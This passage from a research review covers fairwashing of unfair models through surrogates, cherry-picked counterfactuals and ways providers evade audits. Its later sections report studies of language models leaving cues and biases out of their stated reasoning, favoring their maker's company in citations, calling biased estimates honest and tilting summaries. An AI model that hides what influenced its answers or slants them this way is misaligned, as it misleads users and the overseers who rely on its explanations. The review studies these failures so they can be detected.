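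Publishing fidelity separately for each group exposes some misleading surrogates. It would expose the lender with 100 female applicants, whose surrogate has 100% fidelity for men and only 80% for women. It would miss others, because fidelity counts disagreements without recording their direction. Suppose each person scores +1 if only the surrogate approves them, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if the two agree. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that the difference between the groups' average scores is exactly the difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's. A provider can therefore hide a gap with a surrogate that is wrong equally often about men and women, as long as its errors favour women and count against men.

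### Trying the surrogate on other people

An auditor might try to catch a fairwashed surrogate by testing it on people whose decisions it was not built to explain. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) examined this approach in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four types of complex model and four measures of fairness. They built each surrogate to explain the decisions about one set of people, whom they call the suing group, and then tested it on a second set whose data the provider had not seen.

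Surrogates with a simple linear formula and less than half the model's unfairness kept a fidelity within the suing group above 92% on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the recidivism data and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card figure is less impressive than it looks, because those models had gaps of at most four points to hide.

On the second set of people, the surrogates looked about as fair as before and had similar fidelity. An auditor watching for a drop in fidelity would have caught only a fraction of the surrogates. The surrogates also matched other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of the census cases agreed with three other models on 93% to 95%. A provider could therefore update its model and keep publishing the old surrogate, with little loss of fidelity to show that the surrogate was out of date.

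Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that fidelity is a poor warning sign of fairwashing and proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given level of fidelity. If the model is unfair but the range extends close to zero, the provider can fairwash it by choosing a surrogate that looks fair. The range was wider for the census data than for the recidivism data. This measures a provider's opportunity to fairwash, but an auditor also needs to know whether the provider did so.

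### How FRAUD-Detect works

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a test for this called FRAUD-Detect. It has five steps:

1. People who suspect unfair treatment give an auditor their data and the decisions they received.
2. The auditor obtains the provider's surrogate and runs it on the same people.
3. For each group, the auditor calculates two rates: how often the surrogate approves people whom the model approved ($T$), and how often it approves people whom the model refused ($F$).
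4. The auditor compares the two groups' rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero if the rates are identical and grows as they move apart.
5. If the divergence is above a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The auditor never needs access to the model itself. To see what the test picks up, suppose that a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and its model approves 350 of the men and 250 of the women. Here are two surrogates it could publish:

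| | Honest: men | Honest: women | Fairwashed: men | Fairwashed: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$, approvals among those the model approved | 90% | 90% | 84% | 98% |
| $F$, approvals among those the model refused | 10% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| Overall approval rate | 66% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% | 87.6% | 88% |

The fairwashed surrogate has almost the same fidelity for men as for women, so publishing fidelity by group would reveal nothing. Its errors run in opposite directions, however. It is stricter than the model towards men and more lenient towards women. For each group, the test uses $T$, $F$ and their complements, $1-F$ and $1-T$. The divergence is the sum of

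$$\text{men's rate} \times \log\frac{\text{men's rate}}{\text{women's rate}}$$

over these four rates. It comes to 0 for the honest surrogate and about 0.33 for the fairwashed one.

A useful surrogate can hide the whole gap only by making different errors about the two groups. If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, the surrogate's gap is $D(T - F)$, which is zero only if $T = F$. In that case the surrogate approves people equally often whatever the model decided, so it explains nothing about the model's decisions.

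The same formula shows that even honest surrogates can make unfair models look fairer. The honest surrogate in the table has a gap of 16 points instead of the model's 20, because $T - F$ is 0.8. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some of the gap disappears whenever the model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect, and conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely. That conclusion is a little too strong, because this part of the proof assumes equal error rates. A surrogate that erred slightly more against women could show the full 20 points. But ordinary training doesn't particularly favor that result, and in several of their experimental runs the honest surrogates usually looked fairer than the models.

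An auditor who has the decisions for both groups can also find without a surrogate that the model approves 70% of men and 50% of women. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether the surrogate understates that gap by more than an honestly built but imperfect one would.

### Where to set the threshold

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on census, recidivism and bank-marketing data, with four types of model and two types of surrogate. Divergence generally rose as the fairwashing became more severe. In one recidivism example, halving the surrogate's gap multiplied the divergence by four. But the values varied a great deal between datasets. These are the averages for decision trees that imitate one type of model, AdaBoost, with light (5%) and heavy (50%) fairwashing:

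| Dataset | Light fairwashing | Heavy fairwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.105 | 0.206 |
| Census income | 0.128 | 0.148 |
| Bank marketing | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A threshold of 0.15 would separate the two recidivism averages but miss a typical case of heavy fairwashing in either of the other datasets. No threshold would work on the marketing data, because its two averages are practically the same.

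The researchers also considered a provider that knows about the test and looks for the fairest-looking surrogate that passes it. One recidivism model had a gap of 21.4 points. At a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate that showed no gap could pass. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap a passing surrogate could show was 10.7 points, half the model's actual gap.

Shamsabadi and colleagues call the test robust against a provider who tries to evade it, but this depends on a low threshold, which causes false alarms. For the same type of model and surrogate, light fairwashing gave an average divergence of 0.101, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag many surrogates that barely change the gap. Heavy fairwashing averaged 0.164, so a threshold of 0.2 would miss many providers, even if they did not know about the test. On the census data, the search for evasive surrogates did not reach the best possible solution,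 so a more capable provider might hide more than those results suggest.

Honest surrogates can also match a model less closely for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of ordinary surrogates and local explanations on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Rebalancing the training data reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Hinns and colleagues write in their review of this research that a large difference can suggest fairwashing, but some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate.

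An auditor could partly address this problem by training several honest surrogates on the same decisions and calculating the divergence of each. If the divergence of the provider's surrogate fell far outside that range, the provider would need to explain why. This would replace a universal threshold with one fitted to the case, but it would not stop a provider from tuning its surrogate to fall in the middle of the range.

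### Fairwashing without a surrogate

Researchers now also use "fairwashing" for other ways of passing off an unfair model as fair. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study a company that must give an auditor a sample of its data. The auditor divides the approval rate of the group approved less often by that of the other group, and a common rule requires a result of at least 0.8. The lender that approves 70% of men and 50% of women scores 0.71 and fails. It could pass by choosing a sample of genuine records with a few more approved women and refused men than a random draw would contain.

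A supervisory authority with the full dataset can test whether the sample resembles it. Lafargue and colleagues tried several statistical tests and found that manipulated samples could sometimes pass. The company has an advantage because it can look for the smallest change that makes the sample compliant.

A company can also change the model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness the company could add while still giving the same answers for everyone the auditor checked. To widen the gap as much as possible, the lender with 500 applicants of each sex would change 400 decisions, approving the 150 men it now refuses and refusing the 250 women it now approves. If the auditor checks 100 applicants, the best choice is to pick them all from those 400, which still leaves 300 decisions the lender can change. Each change moves one group's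 approval rate by 1/500, so the gap can grow by 60 percentage points, from 20 to 80.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can build a model that changes any decision outside the audited set. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary types of model, it could add less unfairness. Larger audits reduced that unfairness further but did not eliminate it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that auditors should also gather data independently and keep it private, which limits what a provider can hide.

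### Requiring more than fidelity

Detection would matter less if surrogates had to match the model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ordinary fidelity, which researchers measure on a sample, from a requirement that the surrogate give the same output as the model for every input in the domain of interest. If the domain includes combinations that no real person has, the stricter requirement also solves the problem in the segregated town, because area and ethnicity no longer always match. But an exact copy of a complicated model may be too complicated to read. A hybrid model, which uses readable rules for some cases and a complex component for the rest, is a possible compromise. The rules then produce the decisions they describe, but the remaining cases still need an explanation.

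*ExpProof* (2025) requires the provider to prove how it produced an explanation. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model and the explanation settings without revealing the model. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, so the customer can verify that the provider applied the agreed method to the committed model. The provider can no longer use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the settings from one customer to the next. But the proof would be just as valid for a method designed to prefer fair-looking surrogates, so someone outside the provider has to approve the method before the provider commits to it.

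## Counterfactual explanations: choosing which reason to give

A surrogate that hides a gap in outcomes has to disagree with the model somewhere, and an auditor can look for the disagreements. A counterfactual explanation can mislead without disagreeing with the model, because it is true whenever the stated change would reverse the decision, even if many other changes would also have worked. Bob's reply to Alice was one of several true answers, so an auditor has to find out why he gave that one.

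### How much choice the provider has

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they explained 200 predictions by each of two models, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They calculated what share of the features a provider could keep out of an explanation by switching methods. The average was 99.6% for both types of model. On the census data it was 100%, so at least one method left out any single feature a provider wanted to avoid. Getting a chosen feature into an explanation was harder, since on average only about 63% of the features appeared in at least one method's explanation.

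Counterfactual methods can give very different explanations for the same prediction. The model predicted that one woman in the census data earned less than $50,000. One method reversed the prediction by changing only her capital gains. Another changed her sex, age, education, marital status and other attributes, producing a contradictory record of a never-married man listed as a wife.

The 99.6% overstates what a provider gains by switching methods, because short explanations leave out most features anyway. The method with the shortest explanations changed about 15% of the features, so that method alone left out about 85%. The figure is also for hiding one feature at a time. A provider that wants to hide sex, marital status and relationship may find that no method leaves out all three.

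A provider can hide a feature by choosing a true counterfactual only if some other change would also reverse the decision. If Bob's model refused every woman, no raise would have got Alice the loan, and every true counterfactual would have had to change her gender.

### A definition of cherry-picking

To say that a provider chose wrongly, an auditor needs to know what the right choice was. Hinns and colleagues define it in three steps:

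1. List the admissible explanations. For an applicant $x$, these are all the explanations that the provider's methods can produce for its models. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of methods, and $A_f(x)$ the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$, the list is $\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) \mid f \in \mathcal{F},\, A \in \mathcal{A}\}$. A method that involves chance counts as a separate method for each random seed.
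2. Score each explanation with a utility function, $u(x, e)$, which is higher for better explanations. It might reward changing few features, for instance.
3. Rank the explanations by their scores, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider reports it even though it does not rank first. The tie-breaking rule is therefore also part of the explanation specification.

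This definition doesn't mention motive, so a provider whose software returns the second-best explanation because of a bug has cherry-picked, even if that explanation embarrasses the provider. The definition also assumes that the specification is sound and that the provider set it without regard to the results. In practice, most of the difficulty comes from that assumption.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

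Hinns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. A lender refuses her a loan, and its software finds five changes that would each have reversed the refusal. The last column gives each change's distance from her actual application.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
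| $e_2$ | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| $e_4$ | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| $e_5$ | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change the fewest features, $e_1$ wins, and the lender has to tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €3,000 more. Reporting any of the other four would be cherry-picking. (In the preprint that Hinns and colleagues posted in January 2026, before the journal version, the text has the lender choose $e_4$ to avoid mentioning gender. That is a slip, because $e_4$ changes her gender. Only $e_2$ and $e_3$ leave it alone.)

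Suppose instead that the lender's rule is to choose the smallest distance. Income and age are in different units, so the lender first divides each difference by the range of values in the example, which is €10,000 for income and five years for age. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$d(e_1) = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044 \qquad d(e_3) = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

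Now $e_3$ ranks first. The lender can follow its stated rule exactly and tell her that she would have got the loan with a permanent job, €1,000 more and one more year of age. It also has a respectable reason for ranking explanations by distance rather than by number of changes, since three of the five tie on number of changes.

The margin is so small that other ordinary choices could reverse the result. If the lender adds up the differences without squaring them, $e_1$ and $e_3$ both come to 1.3, and the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. If it keeps the squares but scales by the ranges among all its customers, say €200,000 and 60 years, $e_1$ again wins narrowly. A lender that has already seen the five candidates can find which of these rules gives the answer it wants and then announce that rule as its policy.

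Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender withholds the rule that actually guided its choice. The explanation, the stated rule and the arithmetic are all correct, so only evidence of when the lender adopted that rule would expose the omission.

### Auditing with full access

In the most favourable case, the auditor receives the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues simulated this case with the census data, a random forest and DiCE, a common counterfactual tool. In its random mode, DiCE changes one feature to a value from the training data, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first combination that reverses the prediction.

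Bob, now the provider in this simulation, runs DiCE with ten seeds and so has ten candidates for each person. He secretly avoids any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status. (The printed formula for his secret rule has the wrong sign and would reward such explanations with 100,000 points. The results make sense only if those points are a penalty.)

Bob first says that he reports the closest candidate. Alice, now the auditor, reruns his code for ten people and finds that his claim is false, because some of his explanations are not the closest candidates.

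Bob then states that he reports the candidate with the fewest changes. Alice checks the same ten cases and finds no discrepancy. Many candidates tie on the number of changes, so in each case Bob could find one that had the lowest count and avoided the three features. When Alice extends the check to 100 people, she finds that eight of Bob's explanations change more features than necessary. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would contain no discrepancy about 40% of the time.

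Bob could have avoided even those eight discrepancies by choosing his seeds more carefully. If a single run has a one-in-ten chance of leaving gender out, he has a 90% chance of getting at least one such result within 22 runs. If he discloses only that run, with its seed, Alice will reproduce his explanation exactly. Rerunning the code shows that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but not how many other runs Bob discarded.

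### Auditing with some details missing

Auditors often have less access than this. The provider may keep its model private, or share its code without the random seeds. An auditor who can't reproduce an explanation might check its quality instead, assuming that a provider who avoids certain features will have to give worse explanations.

Hinns and colleagues tested that theory with their 100 paired comparisons. They varied the model's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times, and used each run to explain the same 500 predictions. In 25 of the comparisons, the run with the sensitive features locked changed fewer features than the unrestricted run.

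A restricted search can do better because DiCE stops at the first answer that works, so with fewer features to try, it wastes fewer attempts on changes that make no difference. Distance and realism were equally unreliable signs of cherry-picking. Changing DiCE's seed moved the averages more than changing the model's seed did, and switching DiCE's search mode moved them even more.

The paper's abstract claims that cherry-picked explanations are "statistically indistinguishable" from ordinary ones, which is too strong when applied to the number of changes. If locking the sensitive features had no effect, the locked run should have won about half the pairs, but it won only a quarter. An auditor who could repeat the whole experiment would probably notice the difference, but one who sees a single set of explanations and doesn't know the seeds can't tell whether a slightly high average comes from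 a locked feature or from chance.

The experiments also use only one dataset, one type of model and one tool, and the tool's random mode does little to optimize its answers. A provider using a method that gives the same result every time would have fewer chances to blame randomness, but could still switch between methods. Brughmans and colleagues found a wide choice of explanations across 40 datasets, which suggests that the opportunity to cherry-pick is general. They did not test whether an auditor would notice, so the evidence on detection is much narrower.

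### Auditing with only the explanations

Refused applicants who compare their letters, or a journalist who collects them, may see only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking cannot be detected from explanations alone if nothing limits the models, methods and ranking rules that the provider might have used. For any explanation, some conceivable model and method would produce it, so every explanation is admissible. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks above the reported one, and no general procedure can do that.

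They add that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the list of possible explanations is usually finite. An auditor could in principle check the whole list, but it would take far too long. Proving the provider guilty should be easier, since it takes only one better explanation. But the auditor would have to know which rule defines "better" and whether the provider's model would have accepted the alternative, and can't learn either from the letters.

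The result is less bleak if the auditor knows something about the model. Many banks have traditionally used linear scorecards, which add up points for each feature. Suppose a lender says that it uses one based on income and gender, and two applicants compare letters:

- A man who earns €40,000 learns that he would have got the loan with €55,000.
- A woman who earns €60,000 learns that she would have got it with €45,000.

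In a linear scorecard, extra income either always adds points or always subtracts them. The two letters can't both describe such a model, so the lender has either misdescribed its model or given a false explanation. Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern of decisions a type of model can produce. If a set of explanations implies a more complicated pattern than the stated type of model allows, the provider's account is incomplete or false.

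This check is of limited use against Bob. He could run a real linear scorecard that deducts points for being female, mention only income in every letter, and never contradict himself. The check also requires knowing the type of model. Hinns and colleagues note that banks use scorecards by custom and that European law does not require them.

Comparing letters can still expose discrimination, even if it doesn't prove cherry-picking. Bob's original model uses only income, years worked and gender. Suppose he refuses a man who has worked five years and tells him that an income of €50,000 would have been enough. He also refuses a woman who has worked five years and earns €50,000. Her case differs from the one described in the man's letter only in gender, so gender must have affected the decision. Matches this close would be rare with a realistic number of features, but each letter gives the applicants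 one more decision to compare.

They could also count how often each feature appears in the letters. If hundreds of letters mention income and none mentions gender, someone should ask the lender why, though there might be an innocent answer.

### An honest rule that still hides gender

Many researchers think an explanation should offer recourse, meaning it should tell people what they can do to get a better result. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) observes that the field has treated recourse as an "ethical gold standard" for explanations. On that view, it makes little sense to tell a refused applicant to change her gender. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) lists gender, age and ethnicity as features that should stay fixed when software suggests changes.

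This is easy to do. DiCE lets users choose which features an explanation may change, and Goethals and colleagues point out that if a provider excludes demographic features, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. A lender could exclude them before taking any applications, publish that choice and apply it to everyone. This would not be cherry-picking under the definition, because an explanation that changes gender would no longer be admissible, but Alice would still get the same misleading reply.

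Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition tests whether the provider followed its specification and does not address whether that specification is fair. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already identified the wider problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warning that explanations which pick out a few features give decision makers "unchecked power".

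A loan applicant who plans to reapply and one who wants to contest the refusal may need different explanations. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one. A lender could therefore give each applicant two explanations, one limited to changes she can make and another that can include changes to protected attributes.

For the second explanation, changing only the applicant's gender and reporting whether the decision flips could mislead. In the five-candidate example, $e_1$ also adds €3,000 to the woman's income, so she might still have been refused as a man on €25,000. The lender could then truthfully report that changing her gender alone would have made no difference. It would be more informative to state the smallest raise she would have needed and the smallest an otherwise identical man would have needed. Even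 that comparison would miss discrimination through a proxy, such as the area score in the segregated town.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Since detection works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues argue that "ex ante standardisation", meaning rules fixed in advance, should take priority over quality checks made afterwards. Their recommendations aim to reduce the number of choices that a provider can make out of sight:

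- Developers of explanation software should let users control every source of randomness.
- Providers should disclose the full specification, including all seeds and the amount of computation. They should state that amount as a number of steps, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware.
- If a method involves chance, a policy should set the seeds in advance or require the provider to combine results from many of them.
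- Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and test how much the explanations change with other seeds and settings.
- Regulators should agree on a specification for each field, such as banking. It would cover the types of model, the explanation methods, the ranking rule and which features an explanation may change.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about providers who try many models and keep a convenient one. An auditor with the code and data would miss this, but a plan registered beforehand would expose it.

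Brughmans and colleagues considered two ways of taking the choice away from the provider. The provider could give the recipient every explanation, but that might overwhelm her and reveal too much of the model to competitors. Or an algorithm could combine the explanations into one, but different algorithms might combine them differently, and the provider would then choose which algorithm to use. They settled on requiring the provider to document how it arrived at its explanations and submit its reasons to a third party.

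Fixing the rule early does not help much if the provider writes it. Bob could try several rules on last year's refused applicants, register the one that produces the fewest explanations mentioning gender before the next application arrives, and then follow it every time. Having regulators set the specification, as recommended, would address this better than a promise from the provider, provided that the regulators do not adopt the recourse rule and leave protected attributes out of everyone's explanations.

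## Explanations of language models, in their own words and from their internals

The explanations considered so far come from procedures that an auditor can rerun after demanding their settings. A language model can also write its own explanation, with no ranking rule to determine what it includes. Suppose Bob replaces his formula with a language model that reads each application, approves or refuses it, and adds a paragraph of reasons. Every sentence in the paragraph Alice receives could be accurate, and Bob could truthfully say that he did not write it. He would still be the explanation provider, because he chose to send her the paragraph and could have checked what such paragraphs leave out.

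### The omission test

The usual check adds a cue to a question and then looks for the cue in the explanation:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor favors option C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases leave the cue out.

Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions and the cue changes 200 of the answers. If the explanations for 60 of those 200 answers mention the cue and the other 140 omit it, the omission rate is 70%. The 800 unchanged answers don't count because the cue had no visible effect for their explanations to report.

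Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and five kinds of written cue, all pointing to wrong answers. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning failed to acknowledge the cue in 30.3% of those cases. This omission rate ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60% for Seed-1.6-Flash, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The kind of cue mattered more. The reasoning omitted a supposedly leaked answer key 21% of the time, a professor's opinion 46% of the time, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer 65% of the time.

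Results from early 2025 were much worse. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but the difference is not a sign of progress, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

The choice of judge can change the result substantially, even on identical data. For the professor cue, a classifier that began with a keyword search found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while a language model acting as judge found it in 53.9%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) traces almost all of this gap to disagreement over whether the reasoning presented the professor's view as a reason or only mentioned it. The stricter standard, which doesn't count mere mentions,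 is better suited to detecting half-truths, because an explanation that mentions the professor in passing and then argues purely from chemistry still misleads a reader about why the answer changed.

### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

Most recipients see only the final answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a cue:

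| Where the cue appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So in more than half the cases, a provider with access to the reasoning would have a record of an influence that its customer is never told about. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where the cue appeared in the reasoning 93% of the time but never in the answers.

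These figures are rough because keywords such as "source" and "consistent" can appear for unrelated reasons, and the search misses paraphrases. The prompt also told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so a short reply that names no influence is not a serious fault. The omission would be more serious in a letter to a refused applicant, because she asked for the reasons.

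### From quiz questions to decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on seven models making loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. Their program proposed attributes that might affect the decisions and, for each attribute, generated versions of each application with and without it. The program flagged attributes that shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and that the model cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

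Adding one sentence about religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 loan applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped, even though the researchers counted a dismissal such as "not a factor" as a citation. In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing the loan, and as outweighed by good credit when approving it. A reader who saw only one of the two letters would find no false statement in it.

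Some of those flips may have come from the rewording rather than from religion, so not every letter counted in the 12.4% was necessarily misleading. The models also sometimes cited a flagged attribute openly, which was the reason in 83% of the cases where the researchers reported no hidden bias for a model on one of those attributes.

Planted hints often don't change newer models' answers, which leaves researchers few changed answers to count. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences that come from the models themselves. In one task, the user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the model's usual estimate, so an unbiased model's estimates should trigger the donation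 half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time. If a share $b$ of answers is biased and always lands on the good side, and the rest split evenly, then

$$b + \frac{1-b}{2} = 0.9, \qquad \text{so } b = 0.8$$

This method can't show that any single answer is biased, but the total limits how many explanations can be honest. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers land on the good side and 30 of those 90 (an invented figure) admit or mention a bias. Even if all 30 are among the 80 biased answers, at least 50 biased answers don't mention the bias. By this method, Gemini often admitted the influence, while much of the bias in the Claude models came with a statement that the estimate was honest.

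In another task, which is closer to the subject of half-truths, the user is weighing a dull but better-paid job against an interesting one and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which favors taking the dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and in 15% when the user already worked there. The paper is real and relevant in both situations, so checking the citations would not reveal this difference. When Anthropic was making the offer, about 55% of the responses mentioned a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company in this task. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude.

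### Deception, ignorance or brevity

An omission could mean that the model withheld something, had no accurate information about what influenced it, or kept the explanation short. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

If models omit a cue for brevity, generating more explanations should make it more likely that at least one mentions the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, generated 128 explanations per question with three small models. One model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor cue at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in metadata or visual marks. So brevity explains some of the omissions of the professor cue, but few of the omissions of the other cues.

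However, the 90% is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its explanations has about an 89% chance ($1 - 0.87^{16}$) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who gets one explanation would still probably not learn about the cue, and a provider who generated 16 could pick one that leaves it out.

A provider can't fix omissions in models' explanations just by asking the models to disclose them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of all trials, including trials where the hint made no difference, but confirmed noticing it 99.4% of the time when asked afterwards. Mehta reads this as deliberate omission. But the follow-up question suggested its own answer, and the hint was still in the conversation, so the models could have found it on a second look. When Mehta instead told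 the models to report any hints before answering, they reported every real one, but also reported hints in 68.2% of control questions that had none.

Researchers test whether a model is ignorant of how it makes decisions by comparing its reports with its actual decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had GPT-4o make many choices, estimated how much weight it gave each attribute of the options, and asked it to state those weights. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.46, which rose to 0.71 after the model was trained on this kind of report. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave one model's explanations to a second model, which had to predict the first model's answers to related questions. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and models explained themselves somewhat better than outsiders did. Models can therefore accurately report part of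 how they make decisions, but far from all of it.

Deception is the hardest of the three to establish. In a trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model noted in its reasoning that the chief executive's bonus depended on a profit target the company was about to miss by $30,000, and that ending a research program would save $75,000. The business case for ending the program cited sunk costs and better returns elsewhere, but not the bonus. The paper cautions that an omission from a shorter rationale doesn't establish deliberate concealment.

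A better experiment would keep the question, the cue and the space for the explanation fixed, and vary only whether the model would be penalized for admitting the cue's influence, such as with a lower rating. If the model reported the influence accurately when there was no penalty but omitted it when there was one, neither brevity nor ignorance would explain the difference. Young's comparison of cues can't isolate the effect of a penalty. Reasoning-only mentions were more common for a leaked answer key (63%) than for a professor's opinion (39%), which fits a motive to hide. But they were most common (72%) for the model's own earlier answer, which it would have little reason to hide.

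Whether Bob ran the omission test, and so knew what the model's letters leave out, matters more for judging him than why the model left it out.

### The order and wording of true facts

A model can also mislead without omitting anything. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 model configurations across 160 scenarios. They gave the model six facts about a product or decision, three favorable and three adverse, and asked for a summary. One version of the instructions was neutral. The other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but did not tell it to mislead.

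The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. Even in the worst model, the balance shifted by about one fact in every eleven summaries. But in every model, favorable facts moved ahead of adverse ones, by 4 to 17 percentage points, and the wording became more favorable to the goal. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

The facts probably stayed in the text because there were only six. A company summarizing a long evaluation has to leave out most of its findings, and the experiment doesn't show which ones a model would leave out. The experiment also measures only the text, not what readers come to believe.

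The comparison with a neutral summary makes the tilt measurable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead uses a language model to score each answer on its own for paltering. A judge that sees only one answer has to guess what the writer left out and why.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, also compare answers in pairs. They give a model matching requests about opposing political subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, and score whether it treats the two alike. An extra caveat on one side is defensible in a single answer, so a pattern shows only when answers are compared. On their measure of even-handed framing, where 100% is best, the leading models they tested scored between 25% and 47%. Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-14B, from 21% to 62%. They also rewarded helpfulness, because rewarding balance alone would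 have taught the model to hedge everything, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%.

Another approach changes the answer instead of the explanation. If an explanation doesn't credit a hint, the method in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) deletes the hint from the input and queries the model again. The hint then can't influence the answer, so omitting it from the explanation is accurate. In Bob's case, the method would remove gender from the application whenever the letter doesn't mention it, but proxies for gender would remain.

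Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. A model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its evaluators would accept can give identical answers throughout training, then differ on questions the evaluators cannot check. The proof doesn't rule out improvements like those Phan and colleagues measured.

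### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A model's own account may be incomplete, so researchers also examine the network's internals. In this work, a "feature" is a pattern of activity inside the network rather than an entry on a form. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers commonly collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what those texts have in common.

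This can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 passages in Bob's files activate one internal feature of his model. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly all mention missed payments, so he labels the feature "missed payments". A researcher then draws 200 of the 10,000 at random and finds that 30 mention missed payments and 140 mention a career break. The label is true of every example Bob would publish, but it fits only about 15% of the passages that activate the feature.

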